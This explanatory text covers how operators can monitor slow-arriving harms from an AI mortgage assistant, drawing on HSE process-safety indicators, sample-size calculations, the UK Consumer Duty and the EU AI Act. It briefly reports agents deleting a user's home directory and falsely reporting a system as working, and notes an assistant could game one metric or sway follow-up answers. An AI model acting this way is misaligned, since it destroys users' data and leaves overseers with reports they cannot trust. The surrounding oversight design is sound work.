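Overseers can learn from late outcomes only if someone records them reliably. A good record starts on the day of the choice, when the principal or the operator decides what to measure later, what result would count as a failure, and who will check. Safety engineers plan such measurements for chemical plants.

### Leading and lagging indicators

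The usual British definitions of lagging and leading indicators come from *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), guidance that the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, wrote with the chemical industry. A lagging indicator shows that a safeguard has failed to achieve its intended outcome. A leading indicator is a routine check that people are operating the safeguard as intended. At a chemical storage site, the number of safety-critical parts that fail through wear is a lagging indicator for the maintenance programme, and the percentage of safety-critical parts that staff inspected on schedule is a leading one.

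Suppose that, as a safeguard, the mortgage assistant asks borrowers about the exit charge before they sign. The share of five-year loans for which it asked is a leading indicator, and the share of borrowers later surprised by the charge is a lagging one. A leading indicator describes the safeguard, unlike an early sign such as a borrower restating their goal, which describes the borrower. The operator can measure the leading indicator on the first day without past data, but it is informative only if asking the question helps prevent surprises.

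HSE advises setting both kinds for every important safeguard, because a mismatch between them helps to locate the fault:

| Leading indicator | Lagging indicator | HSE's diagnosis | Mortgage example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Good | Measuring in the wrong place | The assistant often skips the question, but a letter from the lender already warns borrowers |
| Good | Poor | The safeguard doesn't work | The assistant always asks, but so vaguely that everyone says yes |

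With slow harms, a mismatch can also come from timing. The borrowers who report a surprise this year took their loans three years ago, perhaps before the assistant began asking. So the operator has to match each month's question rate with the later experience of the people who took loans that month.

The guidance also warns against relying on lagging indicators. HSE says too many organisations depend on failure data and so improve only after something has gone wrong, and that a major accident is too late and too costly a way to discover a weakness. The objection is even stronger for a borrower with one loan, who has no other loan to apply the lesson to. HSE recommends also recording failures that hurt nobody, such as when one valve fails but a second holds. The equivalent for the mortgage is a borrower discovering at month 12 that leaving would cost 6,000 pounds, while there is still time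 to plan around it.

Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, responded that the distinction between leading and lagging indicators is more problematic than its frequent use suggests. For example, the borrower's surprise at month 12 is a lagging indicator of the assistant's question, because it comes after the question has failed. But it also comes before the charge, so it can warn of losses to come. An operator doesn't need to decide which label applies, as long as it records which safeguard failed and when.

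### A record made on the day of the choice

Adapted to delegated choices, the engineers' method has six steps:

1. Record what the principal asked for, what the assistant inferred, what it rejected, and what result would show that it was wrong.
2. Set dates for checking and decide what to measure.
3. Choose a comparison.
4. Set a threshold for action.
5. Keep the record where the assistant can't change it.
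6. Decide who will act on the results.

HSE tells companies to describe what success looks like before they choose an indicator, because otherwise no measure can show whether they have achieved it. The mortgage record could be short:

| Entry | Mortgage record |
|---|---|
| Request | "A good mortgage" |
| Inference | The borrower wants the lowest monthly payment and doesn't mind a five-year commitment |
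| Rejected option | A flexible loan with no exit charge, for 50 pounds a month more |
| Result that would show an error | The borrower pays the charge, or gives up a move because of it, and hadn't expected this |
| Dates to check | Months 12, 36 and 60 |
| Who acts | The operator's head of complaints |

Even a single borrower can compare the outcome with the option they rejected. At month 36 they can calculate that the fixed loan saved 1,800 pounds and then cost 6,000. Loan terms make this easy, but nobody can calculate how life would have gone in a job they turned down.

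The failure also has to be defined specifically. "The borrower is unhappy with the loan" would include people annoyed by slow service or a fall in interest rates. The entry in the table tests the inference the assistant made.

An operator that counted only exit charges could get a perfect result by recommending the flexible loan to everyone, which would cost each borrower who stays the full five years 3,000 pounds. So it should also count borrowers who paid for flexibility they never wanted. An assistant can still improve one count by making the other worse, but the operator will see both changes.

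The borrower should read the record and correct it before signing. This will sometimes prevent the harm the record was meant to detect, because a borrower who sees "doesn't mind a five-year commitment" may object immediately. An early correction is also unaffected by hindsight. A later answer is still useful for showing what harm the error caused, and it may reveal a wish that nobody thought to ask about.

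### Dates, comparisons and thresholds

Checks should be scheduled according to when the harm could appear. For the mortgage, a check at month 12 can find people who still have time to plan, a check at month 36 can find many who have moved, and a check at month 60 covers the whole fixed period. If nobody knows when a harm would start, several widely spaced checks are safer than one, since even the rofecoxib trial did not establish when the drug's harm began.

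At each date, the operator asks everyone, including people who have never complained, the same short question, such as "Has the exit charge cost you money, or stopped you from doing something you wanted to do?"

The best comparison is usually between two randomly chosen groups of the assistant's own users, because people who use an assistant differ from people who don't. Leaving one group unasked about the exit charge is hard to defend once there is good reason to think that the question helps. If a misreading costs a borrower 4,200 pounds and the question takes a pound's worth of their time, asking is worthwhile even if it prevents only one misreading in every 4,200 loans. The operator should ask everyone without waiting three years for proof, and use the two groups to compare two ways of asking. One version might ask whether the borrower plans to move, and the other whether they would pay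 50 pounds a month to be free to.

A threshold, which HSE calls a tolerance, is the point at which a result goes to senior managers. HSE insists that the management team should set it rather than the person responsible for the activity, who would have a reason to be lenient. Some tolerances can be zero. The mortgage operator needs one threshold for individual borrowers and another for the assistant as a whole. If a single borrower's experience contradicts the record, the operator should phone that borrower, whatever happened to the others. The operator should change the assistant only if there is evidence that one version does worse than another, and should decide in advance how large the difference must be.

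Setting the threshold early also protects against excuses. After waiting three years, a team that had built the worse version could easily find reasons why the gap was too small to matter.

### Who keeps the record and who acts on it

An assistant that can edit files can damage a record without meaning to deceive anyone. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) analysed Reddit posts about harms from AI. One user returned to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory, the folder that holds their files. Another user's agent repeatedly reported that a system was working when it had never set up part of it. An assistant's own account of its performance is therefore poor evidence, even when the assistant is trying to help.

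The operator can send the borrower a copy of the record and store another where the assistant can add entries but not change existing ones. The follow-up question should come on a plain form, because an assistant that interviewed the borrower might explain the loan again, more persuasively, before asking how it had turned out. If a model sorts thousands of written answers, people should check a random sample, including answers the model classed as harmless, since any harms it missed will be among those.

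HSE recommends that one person collect the data, report it to managers on a single sheet and raise the alarm when a result passes its tolerance. It also recommends investigating every failure that a lagging indicator shows, because otherwise there is almost no point in collecting the data. Few people stay in the same post for five years, so the mortgage operator should give the task to a position rather than a named employee. That position should not depend on how many loans the assistant sells.

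Keeping a record for five years creates a privacy risk, because the record contains guesses about someone's plans and finances. Rowe and colleagues found 74,000 posts about privacy, including one by a person who had used a chatbot as a therapist, deleted the chats and the account, and was still terrified that the conversations would leak. An operator can limit the risk by keeping only the few lines in the table instead of the whole conversation, asking permission for the follow-up, and deleting the record after the last check. Some people will refuse, and they may differ from those who agree. If the operator asks permission before randomly assigning people to groups, both groups will contain similar proportions of refusers.

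### How many cases an indicator needs

A difference between two groups can arise by chance, and the sample has to be large enough to make that unlikely. Suppose the exit charge takes a share *p*₁ of borrowers by surprise with one version of the question and *p*₂ with the other. If each group has *n* borrowers, the standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is

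√( [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n* )

To keep false alarms to 5%, the operator reacts only to gaps larger than 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of noticing a real difference, that difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting the difference equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

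If the charge surprises 2% of borrowers with the better question and 4% with the worse one, *n* is 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) / 0.0004, or about 1,140 in each group. The operator would expect about 23 surprised borrowers with the better question and 46 with the worse one, and could set its threshold at a gap of 16 borrowers.

| Bad outcomes rise from 2% to | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 3% | about 3,820 |
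| 4% | about 1,140 |
| 6% | about 370 |
| 10% | about 130 |

The required sample size depends heavily on the measure. If the operator counted every exit charge, including those borrowers had knowingly accepted, the same two-point difference might be between 10% and 12%, and detecting it would take about 3,800 borrowers in each group, as in the earlier example of regret. Counting only surprise charges cuts the sample by about 70%, but it relies on borrowers correctly remembering what they had expected.

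One person can't collect this much data. Someone who takes six mortgages in a lifetime has an 89% chance of never meeting a surprise if the rate is 2%, and 78% if it is 4%, so their experience barely distinguishes the two assistants. Even someone who delegated one similar choice every week would need 44 years to reach 2,280.

An operator arranging 10,000 loans a month reaches that number in a week. It would need more, though, because many people won't answer. If 40% reply at month 36, it has to start with 5,700 borrowers. The missing answers may also be the most important, since people who have moved house are the hardest to reach at the address on file. The lender's list of exit charges can supply some of the missing information.

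Phoning 5,700 people at 20 pounds each would cost the operator 114,000 pounds, much less than the 840,000 pounds that borrowers lose if the assistant misreads 200 of them a month. But the operator doesn't bear those losses, so it has little financial reason to make the calls unless it has promised compensation or a regulator requires monitoring.

More indicators also mean more false alarms. An operator that tracked 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would have a 64% chance of at least one alarm when nothing was wrong. HSE advises using only a few because busy managers soon lose interest in a long list. The operator should choose one or two main measures at the start and treat the rest as prompts to investigate further.

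The answer still comes too late for many of the people who supplied it. The month-12 check may help them by reaching them before they commit to a move. The record also identifies everyone about whom the assistant made the same inference, so the operator can warn them all as soon as it suspects the inference is wrong. The comparison between groups mainly benefits later borrowers, and an operator should tell people this when it asks them to take part.

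### What a person, a firm and a public body can monitor

A person can follow most of the six steps alone. They can ask the assistant to write down its assumptions, save the note, put a date in a calendar and decide what they will do if an assumption proves wrong. For a large choice this takes a few minutes, and it improves their chance of connecting a late harm with its cause. But without results from a larger group, they can't tell whether a bad result means the assistant is unreliable or they were among the few it failed.

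| Who monitors | What they can follow | Possible comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | A few large choices of their own | The rejected option, if its terms are on record | Too few cases to judge the assistant |
| An employer with 300 staff | Pension or insurance choices | Two versions of the advice | Can detect only large differences |
| An operator with 10,000 loans a month | Everything its assistant recommends | Random groups of users | Benefits from favourable results |
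| A public body | One type of choice across many operators | Operators, regions or years | Slow, and holds sensitive data |

With 150 staff in each of two groups, the employer would have a good chance of noticing a problem only if bad outcomes rose from 2% to about 9%. A comparison of this size could reveal a serious fault, but not the mortgage assistant's error. Staff may also hesitate to tell their employer that they regret a pension choice or want to move to another city.

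Users could instead pool their records, for example through a consumer association that collected them from customers of several operators. The association would have no incentive to make an assistant look good. Its volunteers would probably be more careful, or more dissatisfied, than other users, so it couldn't estimate how common an error was. It could still find errors worth investigating and compare volunteers who used different assistants.

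Unlike the others, a public body could require lenders and operators to match their records. It could also notice when several products built on the same model make the same mistake, which no single operator would see. It would have to limit itself to a few kinds of choice with high stakes and clear outcomes. Mortgages and pensions qualify, but a family's decision to move abroad doesn't, because there is no agreed outcome to measure and there are few similar cases.

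### Outcome monitoring in British finance

The closest existing scheme to this design is the UK's Consumer Duty. Since 31 July 2023, it has required financial firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers. Under the FCA Handbook's *PRIN 2A.9 Monitoring of consumer outcomes*, a firm must regularly monitor the outcomes that customers get from its products, communications and support. The firm must be able to tell from this monitoring whether products meet customers' needs, whether any group does worse than another with the same product, and whether anyone has suffered harm from what the firm did or failed to do. It must then look for the root causes of any problems and act.

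These rules also apply to firms that don't deal with customers directly, but only in proportion to their role. Such a firm should make reasonable efforts to find out how customers fared with the products it distributed. That could encourage the lender and the mortgage operator to share what each knows about the borrower.

No rule sets a date on which monitoring of a product ends, so in principle the Duty covers harm that appears in year three. However, the Handbook doesn't require firms to remove the effects of a risk if they reasonably believed that the customer understood and accepted it. A mortgage firm could point to a signed confirmation that the borrower accepted the exit charge. Whether that protects the borrower depends on how the firm obtained the confirmation. A record showing that the assistant stated the exit charge would be much stronger evidence than a ticked box beside "suits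 your plans".

The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026) reports a review of how firms monitor outcomes, which included a survey of 56 firms. Good firms defined success separately for joining, using and leaving a product, gave each action an owner and a deadline, and reviewed their targets to make sure they weren't too easy to meet. One firm tested its data on rejected applicants and found that some of its advertising partners were sending it people with too little income or savings for a high-risk product. It ended two of those partnerships.

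Other firms collected plenty of data but had little understanding of what it showed. One had set thresholds for complaints, customer retention and attendance at mortgage reviews but couldn't consistently explain what it had based them on. Some used the share of enquiries that became sales as a measure of good outcomes, although a persuasive assistant can increase both sales and customer regret. The FCA also criticised firms that relied on lagging indicators or lacked a complete record from spotting a problem to checking that the remedy worked.

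Most of the successes in the review were quick to measure. One firm, for instance, added a chat service and cut its first response time from 22 hours to under two minutes over six months. The review doesn't describe any firm that followed customers for years to see whether a product had suited them. The Duty gives a legal basis for long-term monitoring, but there is little sign yet that firms do it. The Duty covers only regulated financial business, so it wouldn't apply to a general assistant whose operator isn't authorised to give mortgage advice.

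In the review, small firms did well with a simple log of problems, actions and deadlines, plus a few existing measures such as complaints, customer feedback and checks of individual files. A mortgage broker with a few hundred clients could add the short record and a reminder at month 36 without buying a new system, though it would rarely have enough clients for the statistical comparison.

### Monitoring and logs under the EU AI Act

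The main duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern systems it classes as high-risk. Article 72 requires the providers of those systems to collect and analyse data about their performance throughout their lifetime, following a written plan. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, this "post-market monitoring" is meant to find any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

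Amendments published in July 2026 postponed the rules that classify AI systems as high-risk and set requirements for them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance harder than expected.

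The monitoring duty in Article 72 is outside the postponed part of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a tracker of new laws, lists 2 August 2026 as the date the duty starts for AI in one group of regulated products. But the duty has little practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply, so the later dates for those rules are probably the ones that matter to most providers. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, which replaces the compulsory template that the original Act promised.

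Article 72 probably wouldn't apply to the mortgage assistant. Leaseurope, a federation of leasing associations, notes that the Act counts AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. That covers a lender's system for deciding whether to offer a loan, but an assistant that chooses among loans for the borrower does something different. The Act therefore regulates the lender's system more strictly than the assistant, though bad advice can cost the borrower as much as a bad credit assessment.

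Even for systems the Act covers, its rules on logs suit quick harms better than slow ones. Providers and deployers (organisations that use a system in their work) must keep the logs a high-risk system generates for a period appropriate to its purpose, and for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. A mortgage operator that kept its logs for exactly six months would have deleted every log from the first half-year by month 12. When its correction takes effect at month 42, the 1,200 borrowers who have paid the charge all come from that half-year. The remaining logs would cover the 1,200 people it misread most recently, none of whom have paid yet.

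The Act makes providers keep their technical documentation for ten years, but this documentation describes the system, not what it inferred about a particular borrower. Requiring all logs to be kept longer would be a crude remedy, since any conversation kept for five years could leak, and EU data protection law already bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than necessary. Keeping full logs for six months and the short record until its last checking date would be a better way to allow later checks while limiting the personal data held. The phrase "appropriate to its purpose" could support a longer period for systems whose effects arrive late, if the Commission, in its guidance, or a regulator interpreted it that way.

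### Incident databases and social media posts

Article 73 of the Act requires providers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, meaning those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Losing 4,200 pounds on a mortgage would hardly qualify, and neither would turning down a job. Even thousands of such losses from one error might not meet the definition, because it covers incidents individually.

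Public databases have a wider scope. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to help find incidents in the news. According to Rowe and colleagues, it lists more than 17,000 incidents, and volunteers and others have submitted more than 1,600 reports to the separate AI Incident Database. Both depend largely on somebody first recognising an event as an AI incident and writing about it. Their totals therefore reflect what attracts attention, and they can't give an incident rate because nobody knows how many choices went well.

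Rowe and colleagues looked for harms before journalists reported them. They used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and it selected 575,000 as being about harm from AI. When the researchers checked 50 selected and 50 rejected posts by hand, 70% of the selected posts were about AI harms, so the true total may be nearer 400,000. The model then grouped the posts into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The largest category, general frustration, contained 45% of posts.

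Posts by people grieving for a chatbot rose sharply when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 and when it retired the model in February 2026, and Rowe and colleagues saw the change in their data within days. They claim their approach shortens detection from months to days, but acknowledge that it can't detect a harm before people choose to post about it.

That limit is severe for late harms. The mortgage borrower has nothing to post for three years, twice the period the study covered. Even then, the borrower might complain only about the lender, and the researchers told their model to leave out posts that didn't mention an AI tool. The method can therefore detect a harm only after the victim has traced it to an AI. None of the 47 subcategories is for advice that someone followed and later found unsuitable. That may be because such regrets are rare, haven't happened yet, or aren't blamed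 on the assistant.

Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and American, and better educated than the general public, so few of them will be describing a pension that has just come due. The researchers fairly describe their method as a way to find problems that deserve closer study. Like doctors' reports of suspected side effects, it lacks the total needed to calculate a rate.

The same technique could work better on an operator's own support messages, which Rowe and colleagues suggest as another source. The operator knows how many loans it has arranged, and it can search for messages about exit charges whether or not the borrower mentions the assistant. If someone writes "I had no idea I couldn't leave", the operator can check that borrower's record to see whether the assistant had assumed they would stay.
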